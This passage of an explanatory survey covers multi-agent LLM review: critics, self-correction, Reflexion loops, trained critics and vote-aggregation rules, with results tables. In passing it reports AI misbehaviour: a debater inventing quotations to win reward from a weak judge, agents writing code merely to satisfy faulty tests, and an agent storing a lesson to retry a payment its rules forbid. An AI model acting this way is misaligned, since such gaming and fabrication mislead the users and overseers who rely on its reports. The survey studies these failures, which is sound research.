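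The critics clearly behaved differently, though. Self-review rejected 35% of the right answers, while gpt-oss-20b rejected 2%. Most of self-review's 18 false rejections did no harm, because the actor kept its answer in 15 cases. In the other three, it switched to a wrong answer. In one of those, the critic cited a theorem about circles in a triangle to argue that the right answer, 17, was too large, and the actor changed it to 7. If the actor had changed all 18 right answers to wrong ones, its total would have dropped to 43, well below the 52 it had without review.

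The critic that helps the actor more may be less useful to a person who reads the verdicts. Of the 28 answers that gpt-oss-20b rejected, 27 were wrong, compared with 41 of 59 for self-review, so its rejections were stronger evidence of an error. But 29% of the answers it accepted were wrong, compared with 17% for self-review, so its acceptances were weaker evidence that an answer was right. This is partly because a rate limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews and Tanveer counted them as acceptances.

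A model can differ from the actor and still be a poor critic. Llama-3.1-8B could solve almost none of the problems and accepted 98 of the 100 solutions. It often restated the actor's reasoning in polished language and declared it correct. Its reviews roughly doubled the number of tokens and changed no answers. gpt-oss-20b comes from a different model family than the actor but may also be better at mathematics, so we can't tell how much of its success comes from making different mistakes and how much from ability.

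### Whether models favour their own work

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own text above comparable text from others. Song cites 2024 work by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that found it in language models. Goel and colleagues found that model judges also favour models similar to themselves, which suggests that a different critic may still share some of this bias.

Tanveer observes that self-review did the opposite of self-preference by rejecting so many of the model's own right answers. But this doesn't show that the model lacked self-preference. Measuring that requires the same critic to review its own work and equally good work by another model. A critic that rejected 35% of its own right answers and 50% of another model's would be harsh but still favour itself. In Tanveer's experiment, Gemini reviewed only its own solutions. It saw just the end of each one, so it may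 also have rejected some because their earlier steps were missing.

If a critic is too harsh on every answer, clearer instructions or a higher threshold for rejection may help. If it favours its own answers, the developer has to hide the author of each one, and even that may not work if the critic prefers its own style.

### Wrong revisions and ignored warnings

Even a correct objection doesn't guarantee a better answer. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) examined 14 combinations of model, test and method in *Detection Without Correction*. In their results, when a model changed its answer, the new answer was wrong between 53% and 94% of the time. They tested debate and self-review, not separate critics, and counted every changed answer as a detected error, even if the model had just drifted to another answer.

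These rates are less bad than they sound, because a wrong revision doesn't lower accuracy if the original answer was also wrong, as when an actor moves from 805 to 665 on the gem problem. After the rejections by gpt-oss-20b in Tanveer's experiment, half of the changed answers were wrong, yet the review corrected twelve answers and didn't make any correct answer wrong. In the AIME debates of Nilayam and colleagues, 84% of GPT-4.1's revisions were wrong, but its accuracy still rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. They suggest that majority voting may explain this gain. Even so, the gain is hard to reconcile with their prediction that more review can't raise accuracy as long as most revisions are wrong.

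To know whether revising helps, we have to count how many right answers it makes wrong. Nilayam and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of the changed answers were originally right, but their GPT-4.1 result is hard to reconcile with that. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to the GPQA science questions, it changed 126 of them, and about 43 of the new answers were right. Its accuracy still fell by two percentage points, so it must have lost more right answers than it gained.

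An actor can also ignore a good objection. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this on 4,181 olympiad problems, using copies of gpt-oss-120b for every role. In one system, a planner breaks down the problem, an actor solves it and a critic reviews the solution. In the other, three peers work on a shared draft and can submit it only when all three approve. Both systems could try again after an external checker rejected a submission.

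| Measure | Critic pipeline | Shared draft |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful warnings after which the answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Rate of successful repair guided by a warning | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers kept despite a false warning | 92% | 71% |
| Right on the first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% |
| Right in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's critic was the more accurate one, but the actor kept its answer after about two thirds of the useful warnings. In one case the critic supplied a corrected answer and the pipeline still submitted the old one. The actor's tendency to keep its answer also protected right answers from false warnings. The rules explain some of the contrast, since an objection from any peer blocks the shared draft, while the pipeline's actor can resubmit its old answer.

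Requiring the actor to acknowledge each critique made the problem worse. The share of useful warnings that changed the answer fell from 33.6% to 17.5%, and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. Apparently the actor could satisfy the instruction by writing a sentence and leaving the solution unchanged.

Yang and colleagues then placed the critique directly in the actor's working context, which raised final accuracy to 86.3%. They take this as tentative support for the view that actors act on criticism more readily when it is part of the text they are working on. But the actor changed its answer after only 22.7% of the useful warnings, more often than with forced acknowledgement but less often than in the original pipeline. Since accuracy was still slightly higher than in the original pipeline, ignored warnings can't fully explain the accuracy results. In a smaller test with Gemma 3 models,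 the peers again responded to far more of the useful warnings than the actor did, but the ranking of the methods by accuracy changed.

The extra agents also used many more tokens. A single agent that tried again whenever the checker rejected its answer eventually answered 78.8% of the problems correctly, using about 48,000 tokens per problem. The critic pipeline used about 400,000 and the shared draft about 616,000. On the easiest problems, the extra agents improved accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

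When an actor ignores a warning, a user who receives only the final solution never learns about the warning. This loses useful information, because about six in seven of the pipeline's warnings were right. Passing unresolved warnings on to the user would preserve the disagreement even when the actor doesn't change its answer, and wouldn't require the actor to use criticism any better.

### Training a critic to find faults

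*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained as a critic. Given a question and an answer, usually containing code, it commented on specific passages. Its comments went to people, to help them judge ChatGPT's work, rather than to the actor.

The main difficulty in training a critic is that raters often can't tell whether a critique has missed something. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. When they ranked other critiques of the same code, they could check them against the known bug. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT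 to write critiques that the second model rated highly.

CriticGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. These contractors normally rated ChatGPT's answers and were not the best reviewers OpenAI could have found. Some lacked the required knowledge of particular software libraries.

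CriticGPT also invented bugs. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include a false alarm or a trivial complaint. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable by generating 28 possible critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$R + \lambda n$$

where *R* is the predicted quality rating, *n* is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ sets how much length counts. Suppose one critique has two comments and a rating of 1.0, and another has five comments and a rating of 0.7. With λ = 0.05 the shorter one wins by 1.10 to 0.95, and with λ = 0.2 the longer one wins by 1.7 to 1.4. The researchers didn't know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT. For a user, it presumably depends on whether a missed bug costs more than the time spent on false alarms.

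People working with CriticGPT wrote reviews that were about as thorough as the model's own but contained fewer invented problems. They received its comments as a draft, often deleted some, and less often added their own. People working without the model invented the fewest problems but also missed much more.

The critic was also useful outside code. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second raters marked down only 6% of the answers that a first rater had called flawless. The comparison slightly favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to. All the CriticGPT results are more than two years old, and the bug-finding tests used short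 code samples, whereas current agents work across many files.

### Training the actor and the critic together

An actor also needs training in how to use criticism. *ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Ton and colleagues, 2025) trained both the actor and the critic on questions with known answers. Suppose the actor has answered 805 to the gem problem. The program prompts the critic for an ordinary comment, then for another after giving it the correct answer, 595. It continues the discussion ten times from each comment. If the actor reaches 595 in seven continuations after the second comment but only three after the first, the program trains the critic to prefer comments like the second. The program also steers some discussions towards a wrong answer to produce examples of what to avoid. The actor then goes through the same process with the trained critic.

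The following table gives average accuracy over five sets of questions after five rounds of discussion, calculated from the results for each set. The first column gives results for a debate between untrained copies of the model.

| Model | Untrained debate | Only the critic trained | Only the actor trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.1% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 79.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 74.1% | 73.8% | 75.0% |
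| Gemma-2-2B | 70.6% | 71.6% | 72.8% | 72.7% |

Pairs with both roles trained did better than the untrained debate in all three cases. With Llama and Gemma, however, most of the gain came from training the actor, and adding a trained critic made little difference. On some tests the trained actor was already more accurate in its first answer, before it had read any criticism, so part of the gain did not come from collaboration. Training can also lower scores. On a broad set of academic questions, the trained Gemma pair scored 51.0%, compared with 57.8% for the untrained debate.

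Estornell and colleagues describe untrained critics as "too agreeable" and give examples of the trained critic disagreeing more often and in more detail, which is closer to what a user wants from a second opinion. But the training rewards a comment for its effect on the actor's answer, whether or not it expresses what the critic would conclude alone. This mostly favours comments that lead to the correct answer when there is an answer key. Without one, a critic can learn to earn reward in other ways, like Bob in the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, who invented quotations when a weak judge decided the reward.

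All the models in this study were small, and each pair was trained and tested on the same kind of question. Later work has moved towards reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues mention DPSDP, a 2025 method that trains an actor and a critic this way, and the slightly older MALT, which trains separate models to write, check and refine an answer. Their own results suggest that developers of such systems should measure how the actor responds to a correct warning as well as how many errors the critic finds.

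### Judging work that has no answer key

In all these experiments, somebody knew the right answer or had planted the error, so the researchers could count the errors fixed and the errors introduced. Much of the work people want a second opinion on can't be checked this way. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. In each of 92 pairs, the model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred.

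Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten percentage points, so it may have done little better than guessing. Baig and colleagues built the test because automating safety research would require models to evaluate ideas whose worth is hard to verify. On this evidence, Fable 5 was not yet a dependable critic of such ideas.

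The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores, and the test uses only judgements in which they reported strong confidence. These steps make the labels more consistent, but they also make the researchers' judgements less independent and remove cases in which an expert was unsure. The researchers' choices therefore aren't an ordinary answer key, and a model that picks the other proposal may have judged badly or may hold a view that some researchers would have defended before the discussion.

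A critic's bare verdict on such a proposal is therefore of little use, because the user can't check it and doesn't know how often it would be right. A specific objection is more useful. If the objection is that a proposed experiment has no control group, the user can check the proposal for one, even if the critic's overall preference is no better than a guess.

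## Reflexion and learning from one's own failures

A critic can give only an opinion about whether a solution is right. On some tasks, the agent can get better evidence by trying its solution to see whether it works. Reflexion uses that evidence to guide the next attempt.

### From a failed test to a second attempt

The loop of Shinn and colleagues has five steps:

1. The *actor* attempts the task.
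2. The *evaluator* decides whether the attempt succeeded.
3. If the attempt failed, a *self-reflection* model reads the attempt, the verdict and any earlier notes, and writes a new note on what went wrong and what to do differently.
4. The program stores the note in memory and drops the oldest one if the memory is full.
5. The actor starts the task again with the stored notes in its context. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out.

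Suppose the task is to write a function for the gem problem. It receives the number of diamonds and how many fewer rubies there are, and should return the total. The actor writes:

```python
def gems(diamonds, fewer):
    rubies = diamonds + fewer
    emeralds = 2 * rubies
    return diamonds + rubies + emeralds
```

A test calls `gems(175, 35)` and expects 595, but the function returns 805. The note might read, "I added the difference, but there are fewer rubies than diamonds, so I should subtract it." In the second attempt, the actor changes the plus to a minus, and the test passes. The failed test showed only that the result should have been 595. The explanation in the note was the model's guess, which it could check only by trying again.

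In the coding experiments, the model also wrote the tests, and the program ran up to six that were valid code. Running the code shows what it actually returns, but the expected results still come from the model. If the model also misreads "fewer" when writing the test, it will expect 805, and the loop will end with the wrong function.

### When the same model supplies the feedback

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) needs no tests. One model writes an answer, then comments on it and revises it up to four times, with the earlier drafts and comments in its context.

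This worked well where quality was a matter of preference. Judges' preference score for GPT-4's dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but accuracy on school word problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its math solutions was that everything looked good. Accuracy rose by more than five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers, so the model could evidently correct some errors that it couldn't find itself.

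Some of the other gains came from incomplete instructions. In one task, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added the word "ALL" to the first prompt. The model then covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first try and 75.1% after correcting itself.

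### Where Reflexion's verdicts came from

The original Reflexion results look uneven until we sort them by what judged the attempts.

| Task | What judged the attempts | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text game | The game, and a rule for spotting stuck agents | About 75% | 97% |
| Questions about Wikipedia articles, GPT-4 | The known answer | 39% | 51% |
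| Python functions, HumanEval | Tests written by the model | 80% | 91% |
| Python functions, MBPP | Tests written by the model | 80% | 77% |
| 50 hard Rust functions | Tests written by the model | 60% | 68% |
| The same Rust functions | The model, without tests | 60% | 52% |

The Rust results are the most informative because each version of the agent attempted the same 50 problems. The agent solved 30 with a single attempt and 34 when it could retry using both tests and written notes. Without the tests it solved 26, because it couldn't tell when a program was already right and kept making harmful edits. With the tests but no notes it solved 30, the same as with a single attempt. These differences are only a few problems each, but they suggest that the loop needs both the tests and the notes.

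The reliable signal for the Wikipedia questions came from the answer key, which a user with a real question doesn't have. The loop also stopped as soon as an answer was right, so accuracy could only rise, as in the debates where Choi and colleagues used an oracle to freeze correct agents. The notes did seem to help, since agents that retried without them solved none of the questions they had first failed.

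An agent may not improve even with a real success signal. Shinn and colleagues stopped testing Reflexion on a simulated shopping site after four attempts because the agent showed no sign of improving and its notes on its failures were unhelpful.

### Self-correction without the answer key

Huang and colleagues tested how much of the reported improvement depended on knowing the right answer. In one condition, the program stopped the loop when the answer was right. In the other, which they call *intrinsic self-correction*, the model reviewed its answer without outside information.

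| Model and questions | First answer | Corrected with the answer key | One correction without it | Two corrections without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school word problems | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, Wikipedia questions | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school word problems | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

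Accuracy rose in every row with the answer key, but without it accuracy never rose and usually fell. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions collapsed, probably in part because the prompt told the model to find problems with its answer, which implied that there were some. More neutral prompts lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy less but still didn't improve it.

Huang and colleagues list Reflexion among the methods that relied on the answer key. The criticism is fair for its question-answering results, but not for the coding results, where the model wrote its own tests, or the household tasks, where the game showed whether the agent had succeeded.

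### What has changed since 2023

Some newer models benefit from a simple request to check their work. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains on logic puzzles in which the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that a formula holds. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. Finding a solution to such a puzzle is hard, but the model can check one just by going through the formula in the question. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Haiku's score fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. Self-correction also used two or three model calls, while the baseline used one, so a vote among several answers might have achieved some of the same gains.

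Results for open-weight models are more mixed. Zhang (2026) tested 29 of them in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* A second pass lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school word problems and 9 of 26 on questions about causes.

As with a separate critic, the result depends partly on how many answers were right to begin with. Suppose a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 2% of its right ones. It gains 10.8 points if it starts at 60% accuracy but loses 0.4 if it starts at 95%. A strong model therefore has to spoil very few of its right answers to benefit.

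Llama-3.1-8B's score on the word problems rose by 25.5 points, even though the model changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its first score of 17.4% was far below its usual score on that test, so the second pass may have mostly fixed unfinished or badly formatted answers.

The bigger change is that developers now train models to check themselves. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% on its second attempt. Training it on written examples of corrections mostly taught it to leave its answers unchanged. They then used reinforcement learning on the model's own pairs of attempts, with a bonus for improving between the first and the second. After this training, the second attempt was 4.4 percentage points more accurate than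 the first. Training used the correct answers, but the model did not have them during the test.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, extended this idea to mathematical proofs, which have no final number to compare. Their model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They had trained this verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then made the model assess each proof it wrote and rewarded it with

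$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}$$

The assessment gets full marks if it gives the same score as the verifier and describes the flaws accurately. A model that writes a worthless proof gets no reward if it claims success and up to 0.24 if it admits the flaws. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1, so the model still gains much more by solving the problem.

The trained model could improve its proofs over several rounds, and when it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified real flaws in its attempt. With a great deal of computation, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human scored 90. Much of the information still came from outside, since mathematicians supplied the scores for the early training, but the model no longer needed them when solving a problem.

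Better reasoning apparently doesn't automatically make a model good at judging its own answers. According to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), even advanced reasoning models often struggle to judge their own solutions without a known answer. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model only to judge its answers also improved the answers.

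Long reasoning can look more self-critical than it is. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of these reflections kept the existing answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reflections used 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The count leaves out mistakes that a model corrected before its first answer, so it doesn't show that the models never catch their errors. But a user who sees "let me double-check" in the reasoning shouldn't take it as a second opinion.

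### Wrong notes that stay in memory

A wrong note can affect every later attempt. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined old Reflexion logs in which GPT-3.5 did household tasks in the text game. In 16 of the 50 tasks that needed at least one note, at least half of the later notes nearly repeated earlier ones. None of the 121 notes for these tasks named the object the agent was supposed to use. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave, although the game stated the correct task at the start of every attempt.

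When the researchers erased the memory before each attempt, the agent immediately solved two of the 16 tasks, which had taken it seven and eight attempts with its notes. It still failed the other 14 within ten attempts. The paper is inconsistent about the agent's original results on these, since it reports an average of 7.6 attempts to solve the 16 tasks but also counts none of them as solved. The two clear cases show that notes can do harm, but not how often they do.

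More specific feedback seems to help. Notes got stuck in this way in 4 of 23 coding problems, where a failed test shows which input went wrong, and in 55 of 67 shopping tasks, where the agent learned only that it had failed. Dixit and colleagues therefore had a program pick out the failed actions from the log and add them to the prompt for the next note. The share of notes that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, but the agent still solved only three of the 16 tasks. GPT-4o mini named the right object in every note without this help and solved two, so a correct note isn't enough when the agent lacks the skill to do the task.

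Newer models also store bad lessons. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. After the payment fails, the agent concludes that its steps were in the wrong order and stores the advice to reorder them and try again. Human raters checked lessons from customer-service tasks with at least one failed attempt. When one model reflected on its own single attempt, 22% of its lessons endorsed a mistake like this.

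The researchers' alternative uses two models that each attempt the task twice. A third model compares the four attempts and proposes lessons, and the program stores only those that both original models approve. This lowered the share of bad lessons to 5%. Part of the improvement probably comes from having more attempts to compare, because four attempts by a single model lowered the share to 11%. Requiring both models to approve each lesson also discarded 18% of the correct lessons.

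A wrong note does more damage the longer the agent runs. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrongly concludes that a software service always fails with a certain setting. The agent then avoids that setting, so it never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake. One remedy is to make the agent cite specific failures for every note, which at least lets a person check whether the note is based on anything.

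### Several critics instead of one reflection

Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MAR*, tried to prevent repeated misdiagnoses by replacing the single reflection with a debate. When they reran Reflexion, they found the degeneration of thought that Liang and colleagues had described, in which the model wrote notes that restated or justified its original mistake. In one case, a function called `double_the_difference` was supposed to add up the squares of the odd numbers in a list. After a failure, the model wrote in its note that the task was to double the difference between the elements, and its next attempt solved that task instead.

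In Multi-Agent Reflexion, three or four critics with assigned roles, such as "skeptic" or "QA engineer", each diagnose the failure. They then discuss their diagnoses for up to two rounds, and a judge combines them into one note for the actor. All the roles use GPT-3.5.

| Task | Single attempt or no reflection | Reflexion | Multi-Agent Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Wikipedia questions | 32% | 44% | 47% |
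| Python functions, HumanEval | 67.1% | 76.4% | 82.6% |

The gain on the Wikipedia questions is only three more correct answers. The coding gain is larger, but the budgets were unequal. The multi-agent version made about three times as many model calls, between 300 and 400 per task. It also allowed up to three attempts at each function, while the replication of Reflexion allowed two. The extra attempt alone could account for some of the difference.

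Huang and colleagues compared debate with voting on school word problems, using nine answers for each method. Voting scored 88.2% and debate 83.0%. A fair test of Multi-Agent Reflexion would likewise give ordinary Reflexion the same number of calls and attempts. Keeping each critic's diagnosis would also help, because the judge's combined note can hide a disagreement about why the attempt failed.

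### When the test is wrong or missing

In a Reflexion loop, the agent disagrees with its own earlier attempt. The new attempt starts from notes about the old one, so it isn't an independent second opinion. But the agent changes its mind because of feedback on the old attempt, not because of what its peers think or what the user wants to hear. The honesty of the disagreement therefore depends on the feedback. If the feedback marks a right answer as wrong, the agent may abandon it.

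In one of the runs by Ozer and colleagues, the agent was asked for a brewery with its headquarters in Escondido, California, and answered "Stone Brewing Co". The answer key had "Stone Brewing", and the program rejected the answer because it wasn't an exact match. By the fifth attempt the agent was still searching for a different brewery, and it ran out of time without giving an answer.

Tests that a model writes for its own code can pass wrong programs and reject correct ones. On MBPP, the set of Python problems on which Reflexion lowered accuracy, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Of the MBPP programs that the tests rejected, 59% were correct. Shinn and colleagues consider a false rejection the lesser problem, because the agent may identify the faulty test and keep its code, whereas a false pass ends the loop.

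A wrong explanation can pass even a correct test. Suppose the agent that got 805 in the gem problem decides that it shouldn't have counted the rubies. It removes them from the total but still adds 35 where it should subtract. The function now returns 175 + 420 = 595, so it passes the test. A second test with 10 diamonds and one fewer ruby would catch the mistake, because the right total is 37 and the function returns 32. So it helps to have several different tests, preferably from someone who hasn't seen the actor's solution. The agent should also be able to report that a test is wrong. Otherwise the loop pushes it to write code just to satisfy a faulty test, as many of Vaid's agents did.

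Many questions, such as whether a school should separate pupils by ability, have no test that could reject an answer before the user has to decide. A developer can still ask a model to act as the evaluator, but then the loop is self-review again, even if it is still called Reflexion. The code in *MAS-Orchestra* (2026), for example, includes a "Reflexion" agent in which a model critic judges the answer for up to five rounds without any outside signal.

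Parts of such an answer may still be testable. A program can check whether a cited study exists, and a person can check whether it found what the answer claims. This feedback can correct the facts behind a recommendation. If the agent then changes the recommendation, the user should ask which facts were corrected, because an answer that changed only through more reflection has no more support than the old one.

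## From several answers to one report

A user can ask which facts are in doubt only if the final report shows that the agents disagreed. Sampling, debate and review all produce several verdicts, and most systems reduce these to one answer and delete the rest. The rule they use affects which answer the user gets and how much of the disagreement the report shows.

### Five verdicts and four outcomes

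Suppose five agents answer the gem problem. Each states its confidence and then ranks all the proposed answers.

| Agent | Answer | Confidence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 805 | 50% | 805, 595, 665, 280 |
| B | 805 | 40% | 805, 595, 665, 280 |
| C | 595 | 80% | 595, 665, 280, 805 |
| D | 665 | 95% | 665, 595, 280, 805 |
| E | 280 | 60% | 280, 595, 665, 805 |

An ordinary vote returns 805, which has two votes. Confidence weighting returns 665, with 95 points against 90 for 805. The Borda count, a type of ranked ballot, gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third. It returns 595 with 11 points, because every agent ranked that answer first or second. Rules that require more than half, two thirds or all of the votes return no answer.

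The ranked ballot produces the right answer only because these invented agents rank it second. Real agents that misread "fewer" might well rank 595 last.

A developer can also have another model choose the final answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes prompts for this. One model checks whether all the answers mean the same thing, and if they don't, a moderator reads the answers from every round and picks the most likely one. The prompt requires the moderator to end with "the final answer only" and a confidence score. For the five agents above, the user might see 595 and a score of 70, with no sign that four of the agents had answered something else.

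### Voting compared with consensus

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven rules for reaching a group decision, using three copies of Llama 3 8B with different expert personas. Under the four voting rules, the agents discussed a question for three rounds and then voted. Depending on the rule, each agent cast one vote, ranked the answers, approved as many as it liked, or divided 25 points among them. Under the three consensus rules, the agents worked towards a shared solution until more than half, more than 66% or all of them agreed.

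The table gives the average score for a single agent that reasons step by step and for each group of rules, leaving out approval voting.

| Task | One agent | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Harder academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
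| Questions with several steps (StrategyQA) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge questions, where it led by 2.8 points on average, and voting for reasoning, where it led by 13.2. But voting's lead comes almost entirely from the murder mysteries and the reading test, and the difference on StrategyQA was only 0.2 points. The mysteries in this set normally have two suspects, so guessing should score about 50%. Scores below 30% suggest that many answers were unusable, and voting may have helped mainly by making the agents commit to a suspect.

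The reading test includes questions that the text doesn't answer. Consensus did better on those, especially when it had to be unanimous, and voting did better on the rest. The agents also talked for longer under voting, averaging 3.38 rounds compared with 1.42 under consensus, so the decision rule wasn't the only difference. With three agents, agreement between two is 66.7%, which seems to meet both the majority and the supermajority threshold.

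Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because the agents tended to approve every answer. A ballot that approves everything doesn't show which answer the agent prefers, so it doesn't help a reader looking for disagreement either. Having every agent write its own first draft worked better, raising accuracy on StrategyQA by 3.3 points on average. Discussion also seems to discourage objections. When Kaesberg and colleagues asked agents whether they wanted to challenge the final StrategyQA answer, showing them the discussion reduced the rate of challenges by 60%.

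### Passing a vote to someone else

Under a delegation rule, an unsure voter passes part of its vote to others. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) tested this in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* on 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions. They had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer each question 128 times and divided the samples into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer, and keeps more of its vote the more its eight samples agree. It passes the rest to groups whose written reasoning resembles its own, which keep a share and pass on the remainder in the same way until every part of every vote counts toward an answer.

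On one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The ten reached their answer through unrelated arguments, and on average their reasoning was closer to the six's than to one another's. After delegation, the right answer had 8.94 votes and the wrong one had 7.06.

In a simplified version with two sides, a minority of *m* voters beats a majority of *k* when

$$n(r_A\lambda_A - r_B\lambda_B) > k - m$$

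Here *n* is the number of voters, *A* is the majority and *B* is the minority. The ratio *r* is the share of its vote that a group passes on divided by the share it keeps, and λ is the fraction of the passed-on votes that goes to the other side. In the philosophy question, the majority passed on 2.49 times as much as it kept, and 53.4% of what it passed on went to the minority. The minority passed on 2.06 times as much as it kept, and 48.1% of that went to the majority. The left side is about 5.4, more than the majority's lead of four votes.

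Delegation raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. It was right where the majority vote was wrong on 366 questions, and the reverse was true on 185, so it introduced about one error for every two it corrected. If a model's samples agree more closely on a wrong answer, the rule favours that answer, as it did on one engineering question. Similar reasoning can also come from a shared misreading, so a minority of samples with similar reasoning isn't necessarily more likely to be right.

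Asking the model for its confidence would have been worse. Sakai and colleagues had the model estimate the probability that its answers were true, and the quarter of groups with the highest estimates were right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all groups. The model was very small and ran at a high temperature, but Althoubi's attempts to weight votes by confidence also failed.

### Having the right answer and returning it

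At least one of the 16 groups chose the right answer on 44.7% of the questions, four percentage points above the accuracy of the majority vote. The gap was much larger in the test on Colombian law, at about 14 points.

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, measured a similar gap between methods. They tested three methods on 300 questions that require combining several facts: a single answer, a vote over three answers, and a debate between two agents. With Llama 3.1 8B, at least one method was right on 57.7% of the questions, but the best method, debate, was right on 43.7%. With Ministral 3 8B, the figures were 62.7% and 49.0%, with the vote doing best.

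No decision rule could close these gaps completely, because some of the right answers are lucky guesses and the rule has to select them without the answer key. A reader who sees the minority's reasoning can sometimes spot a right answer that the rule misses.

### Using disagreement as a trigger

When agents disagree, a system can decline to answer, ask a person, or spend more computation. On Zhang, Gondara and Novikova's financial questions, about a tenth of the answers were inconsistent, and passing those to a person who made no mistakes would lower the overall error rate from about 8.8% to 5.4%. The remaining errors were in consistent answers, so they would get through whether the system asked a person or declined to answer when answers were inconsistent.

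The third option often means holding a debate only when the first answers differ. Hu and colleagues checked how well a vote over three answers predicts whether a debate will help. The table shows how many debates corrected a wrong vote and how many overturned a correct one.

| The three answers | Llama, corrected | Llama, spoiled | Ministral, corrected | Ministral, spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
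| All the same | 17 | 18 | 5 | 8 |
| Two the same | 14 | 17 | 8 | 16 |
| All different | 16 | 2 | 14 | 9 |

On balance, debate was worthwhile only when all three answers differed. A rule based on this beat the best single method by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, though both gains could be due to chance. The rule achieved 11% to 19% of the gain possible from always choosing correctly between voting and debating.

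Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement shows where debate is safe but not where it is useful. According to the paper's abstract, 66% of the helpful Llama debates followed unanimous wrong votes, but the results don't support that. Of the 47 helpful debates, 31 (66%) had no three-way split, and only 17 of those (36% of the 47) followed a unanimous vote.

Even calling debate "safe" when all three answers differed is generous, because the vote was seldom right in those cases and debate had few right answers to lose. Llama's debates turned two of about 12 right votes wrong in that group. Ministral's debates were much more likely to turn a right vote wrong when the agents had disagreed, doing so for nine of about 18 right votes in that group, compared with eight of about 73 when the vote was unanimous.

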